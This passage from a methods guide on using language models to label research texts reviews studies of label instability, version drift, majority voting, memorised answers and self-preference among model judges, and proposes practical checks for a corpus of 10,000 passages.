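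A second task in the same study seemed much more stable. The models rated political statements on a six-level scale of truthfulness, and GPT-4o mini's average closeness to the right level stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 across another 20 prompts. The study attributes this to the model's factual knowledge, which it says produces the same answer, right or wrong, however the question is worded. The individual labels don't support this explanation very well, because pairs of prompts produced exactly the same label for only 46% to 71% of the statements. The average was stable because it gave partial credit for near misses and the differences cancelled out.

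Mao's experiment tested both rerunning a prompt and rewording it. When GPT-4.1 used the same prompt again, kappa was above 0.9 for the outcome labels. With a reworded but equivalent prompt, kappa fell to 0.68 for the outcome and 0.72 for the premise. Mao then kept the definitions word for word but replaced the label names with neutral codes such as L1 and L2. Kappa fell to 0.57 for the outcome and 0.55 for the premise, and the model never used the code for "posed but open", the label for cases where later researchers had asked the same question without resolving it.

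Mao concludes that the model relied on what the names suggested as well as on the definitions. Codes might also make the task harder, since the model has to keep track of what each one means, so the names may not explain the whole drop. Either way, a label's name is part of the codebook, so if the researcher's labels change when she replaces PRESENT and ABSENT with A and B, she should find out why before she relies on them.

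Yagubyan also tested a second wording on ten questions with two models, and the majority verdict changed in five of the 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 runs, so chance could explain some of the changes on close questions.

Earlier passages can also affect a label if they remain in the conversation. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that GPT-4o became more accurate when it had access to its previous 200 labels, even without feedback on which were right. Its sensitivity for nostalgic sentences rose from 41% with a plain prompt to 81%. But each label then depends on the passages before it, and an early mistake could influence later labels. Researchers who use this method should shuffle the passages between test runs. Those who don't should start a fresh session for every passage, which makes the labels easier to reproduce.

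### A new version is a new rater

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about version changes. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study by writing down the hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting the data. Outsiders cannot confirm the date, because Sunkavalli kept the plan in a private record and posted it only afterwards. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and all but one also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored every essay at least three times at temperature 0.7. The project took about 110,000 calls and cost about $460.

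The study borrows the idea of severity from educational testing, where a severe rater gives lower scores than others for the same work. On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below, a difference of 219 points. The human scores are an uncertain baseline because they came from websites where students submit practice essays, and little is known about the raters. The 219-point gap between the models does not depend on that baseline.

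Correlation with human scores, the usual measure of quality, would not have revealed this. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve models. Correlation measures whether a model ranks the essays in a similar order to the human raters, so subtracting 100 points from every score leaves it unchanged.

For the English essays, Sunkavalli could compare the models with two trained human raters. The raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages covered a range equal to 15% to 33% of it. Eleven models would be expected to cover a wider range than two people, but the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large after adjusting for that. Paraphrasing the scoring guide in the English prompt considerably changed the models' ranking by severity, whereas a Portuguese paraphrase mostly preserved it.

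Sunkavalli then compared older and newer versions on the Brazilian essays. The average score shifted in all five comparisons by more than chance would explain.

| Change of model | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

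The shifts had no consistent direction, even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient and then much more severe. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' average score would have dropped by 133 points even if their writing was just as good. Sunkavalli tested models through one hosting platform, so some of each shift could come from the provider's software rather than the model, but a researcher who uses the same service would see the same shift either way.

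Agreement with the human scores changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement. A fall in agreement can therefore be a sign of a new version, but it does not show whether the scores went up or down, or by how much.

For the researcher's yes-or-no labels, the equivalent of severity is how readily the model answers "present". Suppose an update reduces the model's specificity from 95% to 93% and leaves its sensitivity at 95%. The model would wrongly answer "present" for another 180 of the 9,000 passages that do not state the concept, raising the estimated share from 14.0% to 15.8%. If she had coded older passages with the old version and recent ones with the new version, she would find an increase over time that came entirely from the update.

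### Using anchor texts to detect a shift

Anchor texts are a fixed set of texts that the researcher has the model score repeatedly. Because the texts stay the same, a consistent change in their scores must come from the model or its set-up. Sunkavalli subtracted each essay's old score from its new one and tested whether the average difference was zero. With 20 anchor essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100. If the differences for individual essays have a standard deviation of 75 points, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 17 points, so a shift of 19 is hard to distinguish from noise.

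The anchors need human scores only if the researcher wants to correct the model's scores as well as detect a change. Sunkavalli corrected each model's scores by their average difference from the human scores, and the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 167 with ten anchors and to 160 with 100. Most of the error remained because the models and the human raters also disagreed about which essays were better. With a pass mark of 600, the most severe of the cheaper models wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by the human scores. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% but also wrongly passed 16%.

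A single correction may not suit every text either. On two of the four English essay sets, the models scored weak essays relatively generously and strong ones harshly, while on another set they did the opposite. Sunkavalli ran these tests of corrections and anchors after the pre-registered work, so they are exploratory.

The audit also looked at halo, in which a rater's general impression of a text affects every score. When the six cheapest models scored each of the five skills in a separate call, the leftover correlation between the scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Asking about several concepts in one call could save a researcher money, but she should first compare a sample of those labels with labels from separate calls.

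During the study, one provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4. Sunkavalli noticed because the calls for all 12 texts in a regular check failed. If the provider had silently replaced the model instead, the calls would still have worked, and Sunkavalli could have detected the replacement only from a change in the answers.

### Why averaging runs does not remove bias

Running the model many times and averaging the results is an obvious remedy for instability, but it solves only part of the problem. Suppose each score is the right score plus a bias, which is the same in every run, plus a random deviation that averages out to zero. If the deviations in different runs are independent, averaging k runs divides their variance by k and leaves the bias as it was. The typical (root-mean-square) error is therefore:

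error = √(bias² + variance / k)

With a bias of 100 points and a run-to-run standard deviation of 40, the variance is 1,600, and averaging has very little effect.

| Runs averaged (k) | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(10,000 + 1,600) | 107.7 |
| 4 | √(10,000 + 400) | 102.0 |
| 16 | √(10,000 + 100) | 100.5 |

More runs could not bring the error below 100, but halving the bias to 50 would reduce it to 64 with a single run. These figures are realistic for essay scoring, because the run-to-run standard deviation in Sunkavalli's audit was about 43 points and several models differed from the human scores by more than 100 points on average. Lowering the temperature, like averaging, reduces variation between runs but does little to reduce bias. It removed between 38% and 100% of that variation, depending on the model, but changed no model's average severity by more than 9 points.

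Majority voting reduces random variation in labels, as averaging does in scores. If the model gives a passage the same label in 80% of runs, a vote over 11 independent runs will return that label about 99% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Voting therefore helps overall when the model is right more often than not on most of the unstable passages.

In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, a vote over three runs raised the average of sensitivity and specificity on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points compared with a single run. They also conclude that setting the temperature to 0, which switches off random sampling, makes the labels less accurate. But the loss was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the normal variation between runs, so their results support voting more strongly than they support avoiding temperature 0.

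Yagubyan calculated how many runs a stable vote needs. A single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. On average, it took three runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%, but the less stable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%. Yagubyan calls the mismatches "incorrect", but the standard was the model's own majority, which could be wrong. It would take fewer runs to label every passage a few times and then rerun only those whose labels change.

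Voting over different wordings can remove some errors that voting over runs cannot. If one prompt leads the model to misread a type of passage, the model will misread it on every run, but other prompts may not cause the same error. Errors that the model makes under every wording would remain. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, combining ten wordings raised GPT-4o mini's average agreement between sets of prompts from 0.71 to 0.95 and improved accuracy by roughly 9%. Part of the rise in agreement may come from overlap, since two random sets of ten from the same 20 prompts share five on average.

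### A test for the 10,000 passages

The studies suggest a reasonable size for each test, although none establishes a standard. The researcher could begin with 200 passages from her main run, 100 chosen at random from those marked "present" and 100 from those marked "absent". A simple random sample of 200 would include only about 28 marked "present", too few to show how stable the rarer label is.

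She then has the model label the 200 passages four more times with the same prompt and settings, in fresh sessions and on different days. With the main run, each passage has five labels. If a passage gets the minority label in 20% of runs, five runs have a 67% chance of showing at least one disagreement, compared with 48% for three runs.

For the wording test, she labels the same passages once with each of five reworded prompts. At least two people should write the prompts, because one person's paraphrases tend to be similar. All five should keep the meaning of the definitions, but one should list the labels in a different order and another should replace the label names with neutral codes. The two tests need 1,800 calls in total, less than a fifth as many as the main run.

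She has to weight the results, because half the test passages are marked "present" but only 14% of the full set are. Suppose a second run changes 10 of the 100 "present" labels and one of the 100 "absent" labels. In the full set, about 140 of the 1,400 "present" labels and 86 of the 8,600 "absent" ones would change. That is only 2.3% of all labels, but it includes a tenth of the "present" labels, which she cares about most. If none of the 100 labels in a group changes, the true rate of change in that group could still be as high as about 3%.

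The same 200 passages can serve as anchors. She should have the model label them again at the end of the main run and whenever the provider announces a new version, then count the changes in each direction. If 7 labels change from "absent" to "present" and 7 change back, the model is probably unstable on those passages. If 12 change to "present" and only 2 change back, it has probably become more lenient, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

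| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Labels rarely change in any test | Use one run for the full set and report the rates of change. |
| Repeat runs disagree on some passages | Lower the temperature if the provider allows it. Run the full set three times and take a vote, with extra runs where the labels differ. |
| Repeat runs agree but rewordings do not | Look for a gap in the codebook. If the disagreement remains, vote over several wordings and report how much the estimated share varies between them. |
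| Neutral codes change many labels | Check whether the names suggest something different from the definitions, and rename the labels or clarify the definitions. |
| Anchor labels shift in one direction | Do not combine labels from the two versions. Label the full set again with one version, or correct each version separately against human labels. |

Before choosing a remedy, the researcher should read the passages whose labels changed. If most report someone else's view, for example, the codebook probably needs a clearer borderline case, and voting would only hide the problem. Revising the codebook changes the rater, so she should then repeat the tests on 200 fresh passages.

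## Checking whether the model is reading the text or remembering the answer

A model can give the same label on every run through training-data recall, which means relying on its training data instead of the passage. Recall is not always a fault, because every rater needs some background knowledge to understand a text. It is a problem when the researcher treats an answer as evidence about the passage, or as a fresh judgement of a concept, but the model would have given the same answer from recall alone.

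### Three things a model can remember

The model may have learned facts in training about a person or organisation named in the text. Greenpeace, for example, has long supported the precautionary principle. A model coding for that principle might label the passage "Greenpeace welcomed the committee's decision on the dye" as "present", although the passage doesn't state the principle. The label would seem right to a researcher who looked up Greenpeace's views.

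The model may also remember published labels for the same passages. Suppose another team coded them years ago and put the results online. If the model repeats those labels from memory, the researcher will see close agreement and think that two raters independently reached the same result from the same codebook.

The model may also remember the literature that proposed the concept it is asked to assess. Suppose a researcher asks whether a published division of the precautionary principle into a weak and a strong form is sound. The training data probably include the papers that proposed the division and the textbooks that repeated it. The model's approval may therefore only repeat the opinion in those sources, even though it looks like an outside expert's opinion. A similar problem arises when a model approves a scheme it wrote itself.

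### What a remembered answer is worth

Suppose the researcher gives the published division even odds of being sound. An independent judge would endorse it 80% of the time if it is sound and 30% of the time if it is not. If the judge endorses it, the probability that it is sound rises to 73%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

Suppose a model repeats the published view, which endorses the division, 90% of the time. The rest of the time it judges for itself, endorsing 80% of sound divisions and 30% of unsound ones. It would then endorse a sound division 98% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) and an unsound one 93% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3). If the division was equally likely to be sound or unsound beforehand, the model's endorsement raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 51% (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.93)).

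| How often the model recites | Endorses a sound division | Endorses an unsound division | Probability of soundness after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 20% of the time | 84% | 44% | 66% |
| 50% of the time | 90% | 65% | 58% |
| 90% of the time | 98% | 93% | 51% |

The model that recites remembered answers most would also endorse the division most often, 95.5% of the time at even odds, compared with 55% for the independent judge. A researcher who looked only at the rate of agreement would therefore prefer the model whose agreement provides the least evidence for the division.

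A rejection from this model lowers the probability that the division is sound to 22%, the same as a rejection from the judge, because the model can reject the division only when it is not reciting. But the model would reject the division only 4.5% of the time.

The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan say that researchers can draw conclusions from a model's predictions only if there is no leakage, meaning overlap between the model's training data and the researcher's sample. Researchers can rarely confirm this by inspecting the training data, but they can design tests in which reading the text and remembering the answer lead to different results.

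### Famous names in short texts

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) ran such a test for facts about people. They chose the 995 people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia biographies over a year and collected their occupations, countries of residence, ages and genders from Wikidata, a public database. Then they wrote short texts about an ordinary person and inserted either a famous name or a control name. Each famous name had up to four controls: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one with a small spelling change, and an unrelated invented name matched for region and gender. The rest of the text stayed the same, so any systematic difference in the labels had to come from the name.

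Some texts contradicted the celebrity's real life, for instance by describing "a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg, Canada". Others gave the same facts indirectly, with a birth year and a mention of leaking pipes. A third group left out all four facts and mentioned only something like a community choir. The prompt told the model to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine".

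Wang and Song gave 121,594 prompts each to Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models recognised 93% to 99% of the celebrities from their names alone. But when the text contradicted what they remembered, they never gave the remembered label.

When the text gave no information about occupation, age or country, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for the celebrity's name than for invented names. The difference was 14.9 points for age bracket and 6.8 points for country. For example, given "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", it chose entertainment as her occupation. Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine" for these three facts.

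Checking Luna's labels against facts about the celebrities would not have revealed the problem. Luna gave 359 specific labels for occupation, age and country that had no support in the text, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the celebrity. Comparing its labels with human ones might not reveal the problem either, because a human coder may also recognise the name, and a random sample may include few texts about famous people that leave out these details.

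Luna's answer about Sheryl Crow is wrong if the researcher wants to measure what a text states. But someone could defend it, because the prompt allowed anything the text "clearly implies" and many people would assume that the sentence was about the singer. The problem is therefore partly in the codebook, which should specify whether a name counts as evidence.

The controls support the explanation that Luna was recalling particular people. Names that shared only a first name or surname with a celebrity never triggered the remembered facts, and misspelled names did so about 1% of the time. Luna also supplied no remembered occupations for the 14 celebrities it had not recognised, but this is weaker evidence, because at the usual rate it would have supplied only two or three, and there was about a 7% chance of it supplying none.

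Recall was also uneven. For occupation, the effect was 30.7 points for people with sustained public attention and 7.3 points for those whose fame came in a single month. Uneven recall can create false differences between groups. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 passages name well-known organisations that support the precautionary principle, but don't state the principle. If the model labelled it "present" from memory in 17% of them, it would add 85 false labels. That would raise the overall share of "present" labels by less than one percentage point, but the share in this group by 17 points. The researcher could conclude that passages about famous organisations state the principle more often, when only the organisations' fame differed.

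Wang and Song used 300 of the celebrities to form their hypotheses and the other 695 to test them, and the main effects also appeared in the second group. They ran each prompt only once, and their texts were short and artificial, so the rates may not apply to longer passages. Two of the three models showed no recall on texts that didn't give the answer, so a researcher should test the model she plans to use.

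### How a demand for accuracy increased recall

Wang and Song also added one sentence to the prompt to see whether incentives changed the labels. In one version, they told the model to work fast. In another, they warned that experts would check its labels and that the project removed annotators with low accuracy. In a third, they promised a bonus for every specific label. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered fact for a celebrity than for an invented name.

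| Missing fact | Standard prompt | Speed | Accuracy warning | Bonus for specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

The bonus's effect is unsurprising because it rewarded the model for not answering "cannot determine". The accuracy warning is more worrying because a careful researcher might put a similar one in a prompt. "Accuracy" could mean that a label is true of the person or that the text supports it, and nearly all the remembered labels were true of the person. Wang and Song therefore recommend defining accuracy in the prompt as fidelity to the text, and not penalising "cannot determine". For Claude and Gemini, the incentives made almost no difference to these three facts.

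Recall also affected scores. In another part of the study, the models rated applicants' suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10, using only a short note. When the note mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points and Luna's by 0.22, although Luna's increase was not statistically reliable in the second group of celebrities. Gemini had never filled in a missing occupation, so recall can affect a model's scores even when the model passes this test on labels.

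### What masking and a reminder fixed

Wang and Song tried two remedies, masking each name with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]" and adding a reminder that the person in the text might share a celebrity's name but was not that celebrity. Both reduced Luna's use of remembered occupations, ages and countries to zero. When the text did state these facts, accuracy stayed at 99% or higher.

The reminder lowered Luna's accuracy at labelling gender from 85.9% to 77.7% on texts that indicated gender with a pronoun, apparently because it led the model to rely less on the pronouns as well as the name. Masking the names raised accuracy on the same texts to 100% for all three models. Masking requires software that finds names reliably, and a researcher cannot use it if her question depends on who the people are.

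She can also label each text with and without the names and compare the results. When Wang and Song used the masked label wherever the two differed, Luna's overall accuracy rose from 96.5% to 99.9%. Labeling each text twice doubles the number of calls, but she could try it on a sample first to find out whether names matter in her project.

The placeholders in the 10,000 passages should keep people and organisations distinct. The codebook excludes passages that only report someone else's support for the principle, so the model must still be able to tell the author from the people the author describes.

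### Validating a model on public labels

Masking names does little to stop a model from recalling published labels, because it may recognise the rest of the text. The Manifesto Project, for example, publishes party manifestos along with labels assigned by people. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, warns against using these labels to validate a model, because it has probably seen the database and may just reproduce them. The model might then score much higher than it would on a manifesto that nobody had coded.

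Törnberg also thinks that people often overstate this risk, because models learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text and may not have memorised the columns of a data file. That is plausible, but researchers cannot confirm it without inspecting the training data. Törnberg puts the burden of evidence on the person doing the validation.

Having the texts in the training data without their labels is less of a problem. Törnberg argues that it doesn't matter for validation as long as the texts in the main run are in the training data too, and that knowledge of the period can help a model interpret them. It can bias the results when the training data cover only some of the texts. Suppose 10% of passages state the principle in every year, and the model's specificity is always 95%, but its sensitivity is 95% for passages from before the end of its training data and 80% for later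 ones. The estimated share would fall from 14.0% to 12.5%, and the researcher would find a decline that never happened. She should therefore validate the two periods separately.

A model may also agree closely with public labels without using the codebook. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this by swapping the category definitions, so that the definition of support for environmental protection might appear under the label for support for welfare. A model that followed the codebook would then give environmental sentences the welfare label. On sentences from the Manifesto Project, Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions only 3.24% of the time and kept the original label 30.25% of the time.

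Most of the other answers matched neither label, so the swap seems to have also confused this small, now outdated model. The test also cannot show whether the original labels came from memorised data or from the ordinary meaning of the label names. In a more informative experiment, Mishra and colleagues trained two models on human-labelled examples from three datasets. After training, the models kept the original label 5 to 29 percentage points more often in all six combinations of model and dataset, but followed the swapped definitions reliably more often in only one. Training had made them better at reproducing the existing labels but not generally better at following the codebook.

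Unpublished labels provide a safer test. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 27 labelling tasks from 11 datasets that were in password-protected archives or came directly from their authors. Some of the raw texts, such as tweets, could have been in the training data, but the human labels were not public. Median accuracy was 85% and median F1 score was 0.707. In nine of the tasks, GPT-4 missed more than half of the true cases, or more than half of its positive labels were wrong, or both.

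Pangakis and Wolken suggest that GPT-4 may have done worse than in earlier studies because it could not rely on memorised labels. They say they cannot be certain, and the tasks may have been harder. GPT-4 also did badly on tasks where the human coders had agreed least. To separate these explanations, researchers would need similar texts coded with the same codebook, some with public labels and some with private ones.

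### Rating democracies without a text

Some researchers ask for ratings without supplying any text, which makes it much harder to tell whether the model is remembering the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rate 171 countries on 53 indicators from V-Dem, a project in which experts score aspects of democracy such as media bias. The models received only the question and the possible answers, so the task required them to recall facts about each country. The concern was that they might also recall V-Dem's own scores.

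Weidmann and colleagues used the scores for 2023, which V-Dem released after both models' training data ended. The average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. The models could still have remembered scores from earlier years. If 85% of the scores had stayed the same since 2022, a model that repeated the 2022 scores would have matched the experts' scores 85% of the time without assessing 2023.

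GPT-4o's average rating was below the experts' in about 80% of countries, while Llama's was above it in 97%. This suggests that the models did not simply recite the experts' scores, since copying the same scores should not produce differences in opposite directions. They may still have used remembered scores as a starting point.

To address this, Weidmann and colleagues looked separately at scores that had changed since 2022. Averaging the two models' ratings brought them closer to the experts' scores in these cases, as it did overall. This does not measure how much either model relied on the old scores.

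*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated the task with three newer models, all trained after the release of the 2023 scores. The best was JEV, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. It matched the experts more closely than GPT-4o or Llama had. Denney and DiGiuseppe acknowledge that some of this agreement may come from recalling the V-Dem scores. All the models did worse on scores that had changed from the previous year. This could be because they recalled old scores, or because a country is harder to rate when its politics are changing.

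Neither study can therefore fully separate recall from judgement. The direction of the errors could help. If an indicator fell from 3 to 2, a model that repeated the old score would give 3, while one that was merely uncertain might give 1 about as often as 3. An excess of old scores would be evidence of recall, although a model that lacked the latest news would produce the same pattern.

### Asking what the model remembers

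A more direct approach is to withhold the text and ask the model what it contains. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) did this in *Priced Guidance* to find research papers whose ideas the models did not already know. They gave each model a paper's title, without anything after a colon, and asked for the problem, method and findings. Another model scored the answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a private summary of the paper.

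Wen and colleagues first tried this with Claude Opus 5 on 849 papers published between May 2023 and August 2026. Its average score was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 but 52.6 for those from December. They attribute the drop to the end of the model's training data. They excluded any paper on which at least one of their models scored 80 or more.

A model may remember something even if it scores low, and it may reach a middling score without remembering anything. On the 87 papers in the final test set, all from May 2026 or later, Opus 5 still averaged 22.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 27.3. They may have earned much of that by guessing from the titles. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 1.5 on the same papers, perhaps because it guessed less. Researchers should therefore compare a model's scores with its own scores on papers it could not have seen.

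To apply this test to her concept, the researcher could give the model only the title of the paper that divided the precautionary principle into two forms and ask what the paper proposed. If the answer contained the same two forms and the same arguments for them, she could not count the model's approval as independent. The model will almost certainly be able to reproduce a well-known concept from memory, and the probability calculation above shows how little evidence its approval would then provide.

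Failure to recall a text from its title is weaker evidence than success, because a different prompt might still retrieve the text. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on texts planted in known numbers of copies, then tried different ways of extracting the contents. The models could remember one fact from a document and not another, and the results depended on how the question was asked. *Hubble* concluded that any such test gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. At high numbers of copies, a model trained on paraphrased biographies answered questions from a name alone better than one trained on exact copies. A model may therefore have learned a concept thoroughly from textbooks and reviews without being able to quote the original paper.

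Another common test gives a model the start of a text and checks whether it can write the rest. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) examined this test with seven models, using a public set of mathematics problems and, for comparison, 60 competition problems, half of them newer than all of the models. None of the models completed a comparison problem exactly when given 60% of it, but they did so 8.6% of the time when given 80%, because the remaining words were often as predictable as "Find m+n". Anand recommends giving no more than 60% of a text and leaving at least 15 words to complete.

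The test can also miss memorised material. Earlier research found that one mathematics model could complete 54.6% of the public problems exactly. Anand tested a further-trained version of that model, which completed only 2.6%. The further training may have removed the ability to quote the problems while keeping some of the benefit of having seen them. Anand calls this consistent with a missed case of memorisation, but not proof of one. Even completing a passage would show only that the model had seen the passage, not anyone's labels for it.

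### Checks for the 10,000 passages

The researcher needs more than one check, because each works for some kinds of recall and not others.

| Check | How to run it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Label passages with and without their names, and compare. | Other clues to identity, such as a book title, and published labels for a passage the model recognises from its wording. |
| Silent texts | Remove every statement about precaution from passages that name its supporters. Label them with the real names and with invented ones. | Recall that leads to the same label as the text, and recall about names outside the test. |
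| Title-only recall | Ask about the concept's founding paper, or an earlier study's labels, from the title alone. | Anything the model remembers only after a different prompt or on seeing the text. |
| Newer items | Have people label passages from before and after the end of the training data, and compare the model's accuracy. | Older facts and theories that still apply to the new passages, and new passages that repeat old ones. |

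The silent texts include invented names for comparison, because the model will sometimes answer "present" by mistake whatever the name. Only the extra "present" labels for real names suggest recall. If recall adds a "present" label to 17% of silent passages, 20 passages have a 98% chance of including at least one. If the rate is 3%, she would need about 100 passages for a similar chance. Texts that contradict the model's memory can't replace the silent texts, since GPT-5.6 Luna passed that test perfectly.

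Newer passages are the best protection against the model using published labels, provided it cannot search the web while it works. Two hundred passages from each period would be enough to detect a large difference in accuracy. If accuracy were 90% on the older passages and 80% on the newer ones, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points. A clear drop could also mean that the newer passages were harder, so she should check whether the human coders agreed less often on them.

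If the checks show that the model recalls names, she can mask them in the main run. If they suggest that it has seen published labels, she can validate it on passages that nobody outside her project has labelled. Neither remedy removes the model's knowledge of the literature behind the concept, which any capable model will have learned in training. She can instead ask the model for passages that fit neither the weak nor the strong form of the principle, or that fit both. People can check each example against the definitions, and a counterexample that passes this check counts against the division even if the model remembered it from a critic's paper.

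## When one model writes, applies and checks the categories

A model may also approve a category because it wrote that category. A researcher can have one model propose a codebook from some of her passages, label the full set with it, and then judge whether the categories and labels are sound. If she counts that judgement as support, this is self-confirmation, because the same model produced the work it is judging.

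### Following one mistake through the loop

Suppose the model reads 200 of the 10,000 passages and proposes the category "PRESENT: the passage invokes the precautionary principle". The researcher wants passages that assert the principle, but "invokes" also covers the 400 passages that reject it or report someone else's support. The model may also miss rare forms of the principle. If only 20 of the 10,000 passages state it in some unusual way, there is a 67% chance that the 200 it read include none of them.

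The labelling step can't reveal the bad definition, because the labels are judged against the codebook that contains it. Even if the model follows the codebook perfectly, 400 of its 1,400 "present" labels will be wrong.

Next, the researcher shows the model each passage with its label and asks whether the label is right. This can catch labels that contradict the codebook, although a model that misread a passage once may well misread it again. It cannot catch the 400 wrong labels, because they follow from the definition.

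Finally, she asks the model whether the category itself is sound. It might flag overlapping categories or a vague term, but it is less likely to flag "invokes", because that word fitted its understanding of the principle when it wrote the definition. That understanding may come from the same published sources as the concept. If she also lets the model revise the codebook wherever a label and a check conflict, it can change the definition to fit the labels. Agreement will then rise further, and could become perfect with the same 400 errors still in the labels.

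### What happens when models write the codebook

Different models write very different codebooks from the same texts. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) propose an eight-step audit of these differences that changes the model but keeps the texts and instructions the same. They applied it to 668 interviews from one organisation, on six themes. Eight models from five companies each read the same 15 interviews per theme and wrote a codebook. Each model then coded all 13,166 pieces of text three times with its own codebook and three times with the one Claude Opus 4.8 wrote.

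GPT-4.1 averaged 15 codes per theme and DeepSeek v4-pro averaged 25. For comments about workload, Opus had separate codes for working hours, recovery time, stress and other topics, while GPT-4.1 had only three broader codes, so an analyst using GPT-4.1's codebook could not have reported how often people mentioned stress. The models also differed in what they treated as measurable on a scale. On employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated 15 of its 16 codes as ordered levels, such as low to high, while DeepSeek treated none of its 27 that way.

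Each model applied its own codebook consistently, with an average alpha between 0.76 and 0.92 across its three runs. When different models used the same codebook, alpha was only 0.66 to 0.72. Writing a codebook didn't help a model apply it more consistently, since five of the seven other models were slightly more consistent with Opus's codebook than with their own. Tamme and colleagues had no human coding to compare with, so they could not tell which codebook was best. Each model wrote only one codebook per theme, and a second attempt might have differed.

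*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared taxonomies, or organised sets of categories, built by models with ones built by people. Software-engineering researchers had built eight taxonomies for published studies, and two automated methods, TnT-LLM and CLIMB, used five different models to build new ones from the same data. Three models then scored every taxonomy from 1 to 5 on criteria such as clarity and lack of overlap. On average, TnT-LLM's taxonomies scored 0.02 points higher than the experts', and CLIMB's scored 0.97 points lower.

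The three scoring models had also generated some of the taxonomies, so Nakashima and colleagues tested for self-bias. They compared each model's scores with the average of the other two, and found that the gap was not significantly different for the model's own taxonomies than for the rest. This test would miss a preference for model-written taxonomies that all three models shared, because it would cancel out in the comparison. Comparing the models with human raters helps address this gap. Two people rated 32 of the taxonomies, and the three models agreed with them about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Two other models agreed so poorly with the human ratings that the team did not use them as judges.

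A more serious limitation of the scores is that the judges saw each taxonomy and its intended purpose but not the bug reports or code it was supposed to classify, so they could not tell whether the categories fitted the data. When models later used the taxonomies to label that data, the scores predicted agreement between the labels poorly, with a correlation of 0.31 for lack of overlap and close to zero for coverage of the subject. A researcher will learn more about whether her categories are distinct by having separate raters apply them than by asking a model.

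A system can also use agreement between models to decide whether to revise its categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, which reads the records of AI agents at work and writes a taxonomy of their failures. Four models label a few new records, discuss their codes and calculate kappa. If kappa is below 0.75, the system merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test shows only that models can apply the taxonomy consistently, and that its categories could still be wrong.

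They therefore compared the results with expert labels for 117 records. A panel of models using AdaMAST's taxonomy matched the experts with a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.52 when the same panel used a taxonomy that people had written for those records. Kappa fell to 0.63 when all four panel members were the same model. Because the experts' labels did not come from the models, this is good evidence that a model-written taxonomy can capture distinctions that experts recognise, although the figures are for broad areas of failure, not individual codes.

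### Do models favour their own output?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over equally good output from other sources. It is hard to measure because a strong model that often prefers its own answers may have written better ones.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to solve this by comparing answers of equal quality. Two models scored 2,000 answers from 20 models on a 10-point scale, and the team paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They then measured how often a judge chose its own answer, after subtracting a baseline taken from comparisons that did not involve its answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. Having the judge compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by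 31.5% on average. The pairs may not have been equal in quality, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on a typical answer, more than twice the 0.25-point limit.

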